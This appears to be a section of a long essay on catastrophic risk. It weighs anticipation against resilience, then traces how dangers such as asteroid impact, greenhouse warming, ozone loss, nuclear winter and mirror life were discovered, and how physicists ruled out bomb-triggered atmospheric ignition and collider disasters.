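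He adds a second-order principle that people should reduce their exposure to situations where they would have to take precautions against uncertain and severe harms. They should accept that they will always be ignorant of some things, and organise society so that it can cope when something goes wrong. They should also lower the stakes, for instance by putting less pressure on ecosystems. This part of his argument supports resilience directly, without requiring anyone to guess the next surprise.

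The Wildavskys object in the Econlib article that defenders of the precautionary principle assume that a regulation does more good than harm, when they should prove it. Read partly answers this in replying to critics who say the principle would keep everyone at home to avoid being run over. Read argues that staying at home forever also brings serious dangers, such as those of never exercising, so people have to consider precaution from all sides. This is reasonable, but it gives little guidance when both options have an open-ended downside. A system for deflecting asteroids might prevent human extinction, but its misuse might also cause it. People then need to know which is more likely, and that requires the calculations Read hoped to avoid.

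Read also accepts that his first-order principle applies only when science indicates that the very large harm is a real possibility and not merely a logical one. Climate change passes this test because scientists understood that greenhouse gases trap heat long before they could say how much damage would follow. An unrecognised risk can't pass it, since nobody has proposed a mechanism to assess. Read therefore makes a good case for acting on partial understanding, but nobody can use his principle to decide what to avoid when they don't understand the risk at all.

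### Errors that nobody survives

Wildavsky prefers resilience because it allows learning by trial and error. "Without error there is no learning," he wrote in 1979. New technologies are rarely reliable at first and become safer as people find and correct the faults, so preventing every error also prevents the improvement. Bostrom objects that existential risks allow no trial and error. He calls instead for anticipating new types of threat and being willing to pay for preventive action.

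The objection is particularly damaging to what Wildavsky called the rule of sacrifice. As Short describes it, the rule is that a whole stays stable only if its parts take risks and sometimes fail. A company's bankruptcy can make an economy stronger because its competitors learn from its mistakes, but humanity has no competitors that would survive its extinction and learn from it.

Wildavsky had recognised something like this a decade before his book. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) describe a situation so precarious that the slightest error could spread through the whole system and cause catastrophe. They say people in that situation would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. Wildavsky and Bostrom therefore disagree less about the principle than about how often such situations arise. Wildavsky was writing mainly about chemicals,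 medicines and power stations. Their failures are usually local, which makes his preference for learning by experience much easier to defend.

The objection also doesn't apply to part of the case for resilience, which is that food reserves and refuges might stop a lesser disaster from becoming an existential catastrophe. Suppose there is a 10% chance that civilisation will collapse this century, and a 20% chance that the survivors would never rebuild it. The existential risk from collapse is then 2%, and halving either chance would reduce it to 1%. Bostrom thinks that recovery might well fail, because earlier generations have used up much of the most accessible coal, oil and minerals. He adds that preserved information about technology would help, so well-protected libraries would be a sensible and fairly cheap preparation.

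Resilience helps only if a catastrophe leaves survivors who can recover. If a physics experiment destroyed the planet, stored grain would be useless. Resilience also helps bad societies last as well as good ones. It might even make a permanent dictatorship worse, since a government with large food reserves and surveillance everywhere would be harder to overthrow.

Governments would have to pay for much of the spare capacity that resilience requires. Wildavsky trusted markets to build up general resources, and they are good at producing wealth. But Bostrom points out that reducing existential risk is a global public good, so markets may supply too little of it because everyone benefits whether or not they contribute. Competition can remove spare capacity, since a company that stored five years of grain would probably lose out to one that stored enough for five weeks.

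### How much theory resilience needs

People can prepare for a shock without predicting it, but choosing a preparation requires assumptions about the kinds of shock that might occur. Almost nobody would have invested in ways to produce food without sunlight before scientists worked out that dust or soot could darken the sky, as in a nuclear winter. The table lists the assumptions behind each preparation described earlier.

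| Preparation | What it assumes | A shock that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Food without sunlight | Workers, power and transport are still available | A pandemic that empties the factories |
| Food stockpiles | Harvests return before the food runs out | Ten years of darkness |
| Refuges | The danger stays outside and eventually passes | An enemy that hunts for survivors |
| Sewage monitoring | The danger is biological and spreads gradually | A sudden war |

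Combining several preparations would cover more cases, but only if they don't all fail together. Two independent food systems that each have a 10% chance of failing in a disaster will both fail 1% of the time. If both depend on the same electricity grid, they could both fail almost 10% of the time. Short makes the same point about Wildavsky's faith in backups, and warns that in large, tightly connected systems one failure can easily set off others. Finding these connections is theoretical work, even if it doesn't concern any particular danger.

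Wildavsky's own example of resilience also required him to think about how each energy source might fail. In his letter, he recommended a variety of sources, arguing that solar power might suffer if the climate changed, while nuclear power could meet long periods of high demand. Someone who also knew about volcanic winters would worry that solar panels and crops could fail in the same year.

Even so, resilience requires less theory than prevention, and a different kind. Nobody can list every way a catastrophe might begin, but most survivable ones would do their damage by cutting off a few necessities, such as food, water, power, health care and communication. Planners can study how a city would manage for a year without electricity, whether the cause is a solar storm, a cyberattack or something nobody has imagined. Planning this way will miss dangers that do harm by other means, including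 the slow erosion of values that Bostrom describes.

Several writers conclude that the right mixture of anticipation and resilience depends on the danger. Lodge (2009) says that governments have to decide on the mixture for each source of risk. Katzman suggests anticipation for familiar technologies whose failures are not catastrophic, and thinks a general capacity to respond may be more cost-effective for unfamiliar ones. That is good advice if people can survive the unfamiliar technology's failure, but judging whether they can may take a good deal of theory.

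Short has a related reason for thinking Wildavsky undervalued theory. Many hazards that seem new are old ones that scientists have only just discovered, and much of the improvement in health came from such discoveries and from government-funded monitoring. Wildavsky wanted knowledge to come mainly from using technology and correcting mistakes. Short replies that people may predict so badly because they lack theory, and if so, more of the effort should go into basic science. The Wildavskys' list of general resources partly supports Short, because it includes knowledge, and a good theory can be useful in more than one disaster.

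## How catastrophic dangers have been discovered

Short claims that many seemingly new hazards are old ones that scientists have only just noticed. This is true of some global dangers but not others. Asteroids hit the Earth long before there were people, but nobody could have damaged the ozone layer before chemists invented the gases that did it. Five cases show what kind of work reveals such dangers and what people do with the time they have left. When a gas builds up over decades, it is hard to say when exposure began. It makes sense to count from when people began releasing the gas, although serious harm may come much later.

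### Asteroid impact

Humanity has always been exposed to asteroids. In 1932 astronomers found the first one whose orbit crosses the Earth's, and in 1941 Fletcher Watson, a Harvard astronomer, wrote about the danger of a collision. According to Chapman (1998), in *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard*, several eminent scientists made similar remarks over the next three decades, and some suggested that impacts had caused mass extinctions. In the late 1960s an engineering class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology planned how to stop an asteroid on a collision course. The idea that asteroids endanger the Earth was correct and had been published, but it was one speculation among many, and almost nobody followed it up.

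The evidence came from people trying to measure something else. At Gubbio in Italy, a layer of clay about a centimetre thick marks the time, 65 million years ago, when the dinosaurs and about half of all genera died out. Alvarez, Alvarez and colleagues (*Extraterrestrial Cause for the Cretaceous-Tertiary Extinction*, 1980) wanted to know how long the layer had taken to form, so they decided to measure its iridium, a metal much rarer in the Earth's crust than in meteorites. If meteorite dust settles on the seabed at a steady rate, a layer that took longer to form should contain more iridium.

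Alvarez and colleagues tested the first samples for 28 elements. Twenty-seven followed a similar pattern across the boundary, but iridium rose about 30-fold. It rose 160-fold at the same boundary in Denmark and 20-fold in New Zealand, so the excess was not limited to Italy. Two measurements counted against a nearby supernova as the source. They found no plutonium-244, which a supernova should also have left, and the ratio between iridium's two stable isotopes matched that of ordinary iridium to within 1.5%, whereas a supernova would probably have produced a different ratio.

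They concluded that the iridium came from an asteroid, whose impact threw so much dust into the stratosphere that the Earth's surface was dark for several years. Plants stopped growing, and most food chains collapsed.

Alvarez and colleagues estimated the asteroid's size in four ways, one of which starts from the iridium. They multiplied the amount of iridium on each square centimetre of ground at Gubbio by the Earth's surface area, then divided by the fraction of a typical meteorite that is iridium. This gave about 74 billion tonnes of asteroid material settled worldwide. Only part of the debris would have reached the stratosphere and spread around the world. They assumed 22%, the share for the eruption of Krakatoa in 1883, because they had no better number. The whole asteroid would then have weighed about 340 billion tonnes and measured 6.6 kilometres across. The same calculation for the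 Danish clay gives 14 kilometres. Taking all the methods together, they settled on 10 kilometres, give or take 4, and estimated that something this large hits the Earth about once every 100 million years.

The last dinosaur fossils in New Mexico seemed to be younger than the plankton extinction at Gubbio, which would have meant that a single impact couldn't explain both. Alvarez and colleagues predicted that the dating would prove wrong. They also hadn't found a crater, though a specialist told them it should be about 200 kilometres wide. Mexican oil geologists had noticed a strange structure under the Yucatán in the 1950s, but the geological community didn't recognise it as the crater until 1991. This supports Deutsch's view that people often can't recognise crucial data until they have a theory of what to look for.

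Explaining an ancient extinction didn't immediately persuade people that they were in danger. NASA held a workshop on the present hazard in 1981, but Chapman, who took part, knows of no evidence that the work at Gubbio prompted it. Astronomers were already finding more asteroids near the Earth, and spacecraft had photographed craters across the solar system. Chapman and Morrison report in *Risk to Civilization* that some participants tentatively put the chance of an impact destroying civilisation at about 1 in 100,000 a year. Participants drafted a 90-page report, but NASA never released it. Chapman later interviewed several of the people involved and concluded that the chairman, the geologist Eugene Shoemaker, had been too busy to finish it.

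In 1990 a committee of Congress told NASA to study how to find and deflect dangerous asteroids. NASA's advisers responded with the Spaceguard plan, which would have cut the time needed to find nearly all the large ones from several centuries to about 25 years. NASA did little with the plan at first. The official in charge preferred basic research, and journalists found the subject funny. Chapman reports that $1.5 million intended for research in 1992 had shrunk to less than $500,000 when NASA allocated it the next year.

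In 1998 NASA adopted the goal of finding 90% of kilometre-sized asteroids within a decade. Morrison (2002) reported that astronomers had already found more than half, and NASA announced in 2011 that they had passed 90%. None of the asteroids found is expected to hit the Earth in the next century. The surveys greatly reduced the estimated risk without changing any asteroid's path, and they would have given people time to act if one had been on course to hit the Earth.

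Warning time matters a great deal in deflecting an asteroid. When NASA's DART spacecraft hit Dimorphos in 2022, it changed the asteroid's speed by about 2.7 millimetres per second, according to *Hera probe gets 1st good look at asteroid system* (2026). This shortened an orbit of 11 hours and 55 minutes by 33 minutes. Over ten years, such a small change in speed would shift an asteroid by only about 850 kilometres, or perhaps three times as much once the effect on its orbit around the sun is included. The Earth's radius is about 6,400 kilometres, so engineers would need either decades of warning or a harder push.

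The European Space Agency sent a probe, Hera, to inspect the damage, and its team presented the first findings in November 2026. A Russian news report, *Зонд Hera приблизлся к астероиду Диморф и показал новые детальные снимки* (2026), describes a stadium-sized crater spanning the whole width of Dimorphos. The asteroid is flattened on one side and now tumbles chaotically. Scientists had discussed a crater, a change of shape and no visible change as alternatives, but they found all three in different places. They still have much to learn before they can predict how a different asteroid would respond.

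### An estimate that rose before it fell

The asteroid 2024 YR4 shows how better information can make a danger look worse for a while. A telescope in Chile detected it on 27 December 2024, two days after its closest approach to Earth. Three monitoring systems soon found a small chance of an impact on 22 December 2032, according to *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, a review for NASA (Borzych, 2025). The table shows how the estimate changed over the next two months.

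| Date | Estimated chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 |
|---|---|
| Soon after discovery | 0.05% |
| 27 January 2025 | 1% |
| 18 February | 3.1% |
| 19 February | 1.5% |
| 20 February | 0.28% |
| 24 February | 0.004% |

The estimated chance of an impact rose and then fell because astronomers learned more about the asteroid's orbit, not because the orbit changed. Early on, they knew the orbit so poorly that the asteroid's possible positions on the day of the potential impact formed a line far longer than the Earth is wide. Suppose the line was 1.3 million kilometres long and the Earth, which is about 13,000 kilometres across, lay somewhere on it. If every position was equally likely, the chance of an impact was 1%. If new observations then shortened the line to 420,000 kilometres without excluding the Earth, this better knowledge raised the chance to about 3%. Once further observations shortened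 the line so that it no longer included the Earth, the chance dropped almost to zero. ESA gave essentially this explanation when its own estimate reached 2.8%.

An estimate of 3.1% also meant a 96.9% chance of a false alarm. Apophis, a much larger asteroid, had caused a false alarm in 2004, when its estimated chance of impact peaked at 2.7%.

When the estimated chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth passed 1%, the International Asteroid Warning Network had to notify the United Nations. It sent its first formal warning on 29 January 2025, according to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026), and withdrew it less than four weeks later in its *Final Notification* (2025). There was still a chance of about 4% that the asteroid would hit the Moon until the James Webb Space Telescope found it again in February 2026. Farnocchia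 reports in *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (2026) that those observations rule out an impact on Earth or the Moon for at least a century.

2024 YR4 was about 60 metres across, large enough to devastate a city but not a civilisation. Tracking it was mainly practice for more dangerous asteroids. Borzych thinks astronomers in earlier decades would have missed it or lost track of it, so the practice was on the whole successful. He also expects two new observatories to discover about ten times as many objects as astronomers find now. Some of these will probably cause similar scares. If Hanson is right that false alarms reduce public trust, astronomers will have to explain in advance that the estimated chance of impact usually rises before it falls to almost zero.

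### Greenhouse warming

People had been burning coal on an industrial scale for about a century before anyone calculated what it might do to the climate. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius did so in *On the Influence of Carbonic Acid in the Air upon the Temperature of the Ground* (1896), while trying to explain the ice ages. He used measurements of infrared radiation from the Moon to work out how much heat carbon dioxide and water vapour absorb, and then how the Earth's temperature would change if the air contained more or less carbon dioxide. He estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide would warm the Earth by about 5 or 6°C, and that each further doubling would add roughly the same amount of warming. The second finding is still a good approximation.

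Arrhenius understood most of how carbon dioxide warms the climate but saw no danger in it. The coal burnt each year in the 1890s released carbon dioxide equal to about a thousandth of the amount already in the air, so doubling that amount would have taken at least a thousand years at that rate. In a later book, *Worlds in the Making*, he hoped for milder climates and larger harvests. His physics was better than his forecast of how much fuel people would burn, and he judged the effects of warming as someone living in a cold country.

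Most scientists then dropped the idea for decades. In 1900 the physicist Knut Ångström reported an experiment that seemed to show that the carbon dioxide in the air already absorbed nearly all the radiation it could, so adding more would make little difference. This was wrong because heat escapes to space from the thin upper air, where additional carbon dioxide still traps more of it. Physicists didn't work this out properly until the 1950s.

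Guy Callendar, an English steam engineer who studied the climate in his spare time, revived the theory in 1938. He collected temperature records from about 200 weather stations and found that the world had warmed by about 0.005°C a year over the previous half-century. He attributed 0.003°C of this to carbon dioxide from fuel. Callendar too thought the warming would be welcome, partly because it might delay the next ice age. Most meteorologists doubted him, with some reason, since he relied on old carbon dioxide measurements of very uneven quality.

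Charles David Keeling settled that question by measuring the gas properly. He began on Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii, in 1958, when the air contained about 315 parts per million of carbon dioxide. Within a few years, he could show that the amount was rising every year, and it has since passed 420. But scientists could not work out from his measurements alone how much warming to expect. They also needed models of how heat moves through the whole depth of the atmosphere. Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald published the first really sound one in 1967. They calculated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the surface by about 2°C. In 1979 a committee of the United States National Academy of Sciences, chaired by Jule Charney, put the figure between 1.5 and 4.5°C, and probably near 3.

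Scientists had a fairly good estimate of the warming by 1979, 83 years after Arrhenius made the first one. Governments agreed on a climate treaty in 1992, but worldwide emissions kept rising long afterwards. People were already burning coal when Arrhenius did his calculation, so there was no lead time before exposure began. They had about a century before the warming became severe, but largely failed to use it. The early theorists gave nobody a reason to act, because they expected warming to be beneficial. Their successors did warn of harm, but the remedy was to replace the world's main sources of energy.

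### The ozone layer

The ozone layer shields the Earth's surface from most of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. American companies began putting it at risk around 1930, when they introduced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as a safe replacement for the poisonous gases then used in refrigerators. CFCs don't burn and hardly react with anything. In the early 1970s James Lovelock, a British scientist who had invented an extremely sensitive detector, found traces of them in the air over the Atlantic. He and his co-authors wrote in 1973 that the gases posed "no conceivable hazard". Lovelock lacked the theory that would have shown why his observations mattered.

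Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland supplied it the next year in *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes*. They asked what finally happens to gases that nothing near the ground can destroy. Their answer was that CFCs drift up for decades until they reach the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

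ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is free again at the end of the cycle and can repeat it many thousands of times, so even a trace of the gas could do a lot of damage. Molina and Rowland estimated that CFCs would stay in the air for 40 to 150 years, so the harm would continue long after people stopped releasing them.

The United States acted on theory when it banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, before anyone had observed ozone loss that they could blame on CFCs. But companies found other uses for the gases, and the theory looked less alarming as chemists refined it. In 1979 the National Academy of Sciences predicted that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone, but by 1984 it expected only 2 to 4%.

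Meanwhile British scientists had been measuring ozone at Halley, a research station in Antarctica, since the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58. When they began, nobody suspected that CFCs could damage the ozone layer. By 1984 the layer above Halley in spring was only about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades, according to *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole* by UKRI, Britain's public research funder. Jonathan Shanklin, who analysed the figures, at first thought the decline might be peculiar to Antarctica. EBSCO's *Researchers Discover a Hole in the Ozone Layer* explains that a second station about a thousand miles away had also recorded a decline, so a faulty instrument was an unlikely cause.

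Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin published the results in May 1985 in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*. They pointed out that the existing models described the air at 30 degrees north and predicted only small changes for at least another decade. People had treated these predictions as estimates for the whole planet by default. The theory had been right about chlorine but had given false reassurance about Antarctica, where the damage was worst. When scientists re-examined satellite records, they confirmed that the October ozone minimum over Antarctica had fallen by 40% between 1979 and 1985.

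The models included reactions between gases, but not reactions on the thin clouds that form in the Antarctic stratosphere in winter, when it is extremely cold. In 1986 atmospheric chemists proposed that reactions on the cloud particles turn harmless chlorine compounds into forms that attack ozone when the sun returns. Farman and colleagues had rightly suspected chlorine and extreme cold, but had suggested a different reaction. Later in 1986 Susan Solomon led an expedition to Antarctica, and her team's measurements, together with those from research aircraft in 1987, showed that chlorine was responsible for the ozone loss.

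In September 1987, before scientists had published the main results of the aircraft flights, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of CFCs. BBC Radio 4's *The Ozone Hole Thirty Years On* credits the 1985 paper with helping to persuade them. This is very plausible, though in March 1985, two months before the paper appeared, governments had already agreed to negotiate about the ozone layer. Later amendments turned the reduction into a ban.

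Even this fairly quick response came late. *Continued decline of total ozone over Halley, Antarctica, since 1985* (Jones and Shanklin, 1995) reported that the losses had continued for another decade, and a 2022 United Nations assessment projected that the Antarctic ozone layer would not recover until about 2066. The treaty also depended on continued monitoring. After scientists noticed an unexpected rise in emissions of one CFC, researchers traced much of it to two Chinese provinces, according to *How one Nature paper in 1985*.

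People were also lucky in their choice of chemicals. Bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than the chlorine in CFCs. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, said in his 1995 Nobel lecture that if industry had developed bromine compounds instead of CFCs, there would have been an ozone hole everywhere and in every season by the 1970s. Hardly anyone had considered such effects when companies chose CFCs.

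### Nuclear winter

Scientists worried from the beginning that nuclear weapons might harm the whole planet. After they dismissed the fear that a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, they focused mostly on fallout. Beard and Torres quote the 1955 manifesto by Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and others, which warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race by spreading radioactive particles. Although many able people were looking for global effects of nuclear war, they overlooked the effects of smoke for almost 40 years.

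Paul Crutzen and John Birks expected to write mainly about ozone when *Ambio*, a Swedish environmental journal, asked for an article on what a nuclear war would do to the atmosphere. They discovered the danger from smoke when they also considered fires in *The Atmosphere after a Nuclear War: Twilight at Noon* (1982). They calculated that if a million square kilometres of forest burnt, the fires would release 200 to 400 million tonnes of smoke particles, enough to darken much of the northern hemisphere for weeks.

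In *Nuclear Winter* (1983), Richard Turco and four colleagues, including Carl Sagan, simulated how a nuclear war would affect temperatures. They added the soot from burning cities, which absorbs sunlight much better than forest smoke. In their model, a war with several thousand megatons of explosions could lower land temperatures to between −15 and −25°C. Members of the group had studied dust storms on Mars and the dust cloud from the impact that Alvarez and colleagues had proposed. This is a good example of what Deutsch calls reach, since work on the dinosaurs' extinction and Mars exposed a danger that thousands of weapons already posed.

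The first model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, without winds, seasons or the warmth stored in the oceans. Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model and found in 1986 that the cooling would be milder and shorter, more like a nuclear autumn. They thought it extremely unlikely that the climate effects would wipe out humanity. In 1991 Sagan warned that smoke from burning oil wells in Kuwait might disrupt the climate across much of Asia, but most of the smoke stayed low in the atmosphere and the effects were regional.

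The dispute resumed in 2007, when Alan Robock, Turco and others used modern climate models. They found that soot would stay in the upper atmosphere for years, and that even a war between India and Pakistan with 100 small nuclear weapons could cool the world by more than 1°C. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fires from such a war in detail and found that far less soot would reach the upper atmosphere.

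Most of the disagreement is about the fires, because the amount of soot in the stratosphere is the product of four quantities: how much fuel the targets contain, what share of it burns, how much soot it gives off per tonne burned and what share of the soot rises high enough. If each could be half or double its best estimate, the total could be anywhere from a sixteenth of the central figure to 16 times as much. The effect might be hard to notice at the low end of this range, and it might starve billions of people at the high end.

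*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a United States National Academies study requested by Congress, traced the chain of causes from the choice of targets to the effects on food and society. It found important gaps in data and models along that chain and recommended research to narrow them. More than 40 years of theory have established that nuclear winter is a serious possibility, but not how bad it would be.

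It is also hard to say how much the discovery of nuclear winter contributed to disarmament. The world had about 70,000 nuclear weapons in 1986 and has about 12,000 now. Mikhail Gorbachev later said that the research had influenced him, but he had other strong reasons to disarm, including the cost of the weapons. The danger also existed before anyone discovered it, so if the superpowers had fought a nuclear war in 1962, their governments would have learned about nuclear winter only after it began.

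### Mirror life

Living things build their proteins and DNA from only one of two mirror-image forms, and mirror life would use the other. Chemists have made mirror versions of some molecules, which may be useful as medicines, but nobody has made a mirror organism.

In December 2024 Kate Adamala and 37 colleagues recommended in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that this would be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for the work. They argued that the immune defences of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise mirror bacteria, which could then spread widely and cause lethal infections in many species. They expected that making such bacteria would take at least ten years. Several of them had a professional interest in the work they wanted to stop, and Adamala gave up her own research towards a mirror cell.

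The scientists who warned about mirror cells had to argue from theory, since the only direct test would be to make one. They combined what immunologists, ecologists and synthetic biologists already knew, and published a technical report of about 300 pages so that others could check the reasoning. Publishing it carried some risk of drawing attention to a dangerous idea, which Bostrom calls an attention hazard. But scientists had openly discussed making mirror cells for years, and researchers could agree to avoid the danger only if they knew about it.

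Scientists and funders met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025 to discuss the warning, and held further meetings in Britain and Singapore. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium on creating mirror cells. Most of the remaining disagreement is about which research to restrict. Research on mirror molecules has medical uses, but some of it would also make a mirror cell easier to create. Some chemists fear that broad restrictions would block useful work to prevent something that may be decades away or impossible.

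None of these recommendations binds any laboratory. Researchers can fairly easily give up a project that nobody can yet complete, but the agreement will be harder to keep when the remaining steps become cheap. Still, the researchers who might have created the danger heard about it at least a decade in advance, which did not happen in any of the other four cases.

### The record side by side

Distinguishing revealed dangers from created ones requires knowing both when a danger arose and when it was discovered. Earlier inventions created the dangers from coal, CFCs and nuclear weapons, and people were exposed to them without knowing it until later research revealed them.

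| Danger | Origin | Exposure began | How people recognised it | Lead time before exposure | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact | Natural | Before humans existed | Early speculation (1941), then a chance finding in clay (1980) | None, though a particular asteroid may give decades | Surveys and a deflection test |
| Greenhouse warming | Created by burning fossil fuels | Industrial Revolution | Theory (1896), then measurements and models | None, but about a century before severe warming | A treaty in 1992, while emissions kept rising |
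| Ozone loss | Created by CFCs | About 1930 | Theory (1974), then an unpredicted observation (1985) | None | Partial bans, then the Montreal Protocol (1987) |
| Nuclear winter | Created by nuclear weapons | From 1945, as arsenals grew | Theory (1982 and 1983) | None | More research, and an uncertain effect on disarmament |
| Mirror life | Would be created by a future organism | Not yet | Theory (2024) | Probably ten years or more | Voluntary restraint |

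Theory came before any observed harm in four of the five cases, which counts against Hanson's advice to wait until problems appear. But theory was rarely enough. Chemists would probably have gone on underestimating the loss of ozone if a few people at Halley had not kept up routine measurements for almost 30 years. Chance also helped, both at Gubbio and in the discovery of nuclear winter. Planning research to produce such accidents reliably would be hard, although a society with more scientists working on more subjects will presumably have more of them.

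The response to a discovery has often been slow. NASA's goal of finding the large asteroids came 57 years after Watson's warning about asteroids, and a climate treaty came 96 years after Arrhenius's calculation. A treaty on CFCs came only 13 years after Molina and Rowland's discovery. They had identified a particular product as the cause, a few companies made most of it, and those companies could develop and sell substitutes.

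## Dangers that theory has ruled out

Theory can also rule out dangers. Several times, physicists have worked out what a feared catastrophe would require and concluded that it would not happen. People relied on these conclusions when they tested the atomic bomb and switched on powerful particle colliders. If the physicists had been wrong, nobody would have been left to correct them, so it matters a great deal how far such conclusions can be trusted.

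### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

The fear that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere spread from a meeting in Berkeley in 1942. As Wiescher and Langanke (2024) explain in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the explosion might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. The energy released could then heat the neighbouring air and make the reaction spread. J. Robert Oppenheimer consulted Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, and they agreed that only further experiments could confirm that the atmosphere would not ignite. Hans Bethe, the head of theory at Los Alamos, estimated that the chance was very low. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so physicists could not rule out ignition when the first test took place in July 1945.

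Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the reasoning in a secret report in 1946, a year after the test. A fire spreads only if the burning material produces energy faster than it loses it, so they compared the two rates over a range of temperatures. The main gain would come when two nitrogen nuclei fused and broke up into a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus. The main loss would come from electrons, which take energy from the hot nuclei and emit it as X-rays. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes. The physicists called the ratio of losses to gains the safety factor, and the reaction could sustain itself only if this ratio fell below 1.

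They did not know how often colliding nitrogen nuclei would react, so they assumed reactions were about as frequent as the size of the nuclei allowed. Wherever else they were unsure, they chose the more dangerous assumption. Energy losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin narrowed as the air got hotter, and at about 100 billion degrees the losses were less than three times the gains. But by their figures, a fission bomb would have to burn more than a million kilograms of fuel to heat enough air to that temperature, and the bomb tested in 1945 contained about six kilograms. In a larger volume of hot air, collisions between X-rays and electrons would carry away still more energy.

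This is a good way to reason about a poorly understood danger, because the physicists did not need to know the true reaction rate, only a rate that it was very unlikely to exceed. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, points out that they acknowledged a remote possibility that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way. They wanted more research because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

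That support came later. In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge built an accelerator to measure how readily such nuclei fuse, and found that nitrogen reacts less often than Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had assumed. According to Wiescher and Langanke, the experimenters did not know at the time why anyone wanted the data. In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, two physicists at Livermore, found that igniting the oceans would require seawater with twenty times its actual amount of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and a bomb with a yield of 20 million megatons.

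In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported a much less reassuring figure. She wrote that Compton had decided to cancel the test if the chance of global catastrophe was more than three in a million, and that the calculated chance had come out slightly lower. Kent found no calculation that would give such a number. When he asked Bethe about it through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe said the number was "far, far too large" and suggested that Compton had made it up. But Compton never corrected Buck's account, so he may have thought a risk of about this size was acceptable. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, such a risk would have meant roughly 7,000 expected deaths, without counting future generations.

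### Three ways a collider might destroy the world

Particle colliders raised similar fears half a century later. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory, smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. In 1999, shortly before it started, a magazine published a letter from a reader who feared that it might create a black hole. According to Johnson's *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible, but added that the collider might conceivably produce "strangelets". He thought a disaster implausible, but newspapers took up the story.

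Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Jaffe, Busza and Wilczek, to review the danger. They considered three possible catastrophes in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. They quickly dismissed black holes because, even on generous assumptions, gravity in the collisions would be only about 10⁻²² of the strength required to form one.

Another possibility was vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If it isn't, a violent enough disturbance might create a bubble of lower-energy vacuum, which would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

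The reviewers examined strangelets most carefully. A strangelet is a small lump of strange matter, which would contain strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks found in ordinary nuclei. Some theorists have suggested that strange matter might be more stable than ordinary matter. A negatively charged strangelet would attract and absorb a positively charged nucleus. This would make the strangelet positive, but it could then capture electrons until it was negative again and absorb another nucleus. It might go on growing until it had consumed the Earth.

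For this to happen, strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, and tiny lumps of it, called strangelets, would have to last long enough to come to rest. Their most stable form would have to be negatively charged, since electrons would shield a positive strangelet from other nuclei. A collision would also have to be able to make one. Jaffe and colleagues thought each condition unlikely. Strangelets are cold and dense, whereas the collisions are extremely hot, so they compared making one to producing an ice cube in a furnace. Extrapolating from the lighter nuclei that form in such collisions, they expected about one dangerous strangelet in 10⁴⁶ collisions. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, so the chance of making a dangerous strangelet in that time would be about 2 × 10⁻³⁵.

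### The cosmic-ray argument

The reviewers also had evidence that depended less on the theory of strange matter. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been colliding with one another and with the Moon for billions of years. If such collisions could cause a catastrophe, one should have happened already. Piet Hut and Martin Rees used this argument in 1983 to show that colliders would not trigger vacuum decay. About 10⁴⁷ collisions comparable to those at RHIC have occurred in the part of the universe that could have affected the Earth by now. If none of them caused vacuum decay, the chance that one of RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions would do so is at most about 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

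The argument is weaker for strangelets because of a difference in speed. In a collider, two nuclei meet head-on, so whatever they produce may be nearly at rest. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus on the Moon, the products keep moving fast. A strangelet created there might break up in the lunar soil before it slowed enough to grow, even though one made at RHIC would survive.

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, avoided this problem by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Some of these collisions would leave slow strangelets, which would drift into clouds of gas, end up inside new stars and destroy them in explosions resembling supernovae. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, so dangerous strangelets must be very rare. This argument also has a gap, because strangelets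 that survived for a fraction of a second but not for millions of years would decay before reaching a star and still have time to start growing in a laboratory.

The table shows how much the limits on the strangelet risk depend on such assumptions. It covers ten years of RHIC operation and uses a world population of 6 billion.

| Evidence | Upper limit on the chance of disaster | Expected deaths at that limit |
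|---|---|---|
| The Moon, iron hitting iron at energies below RHIC's | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Stars, gold hitting gold at RHIC's energy | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| The Moon, gold hitting iron at energies below RHIC's | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
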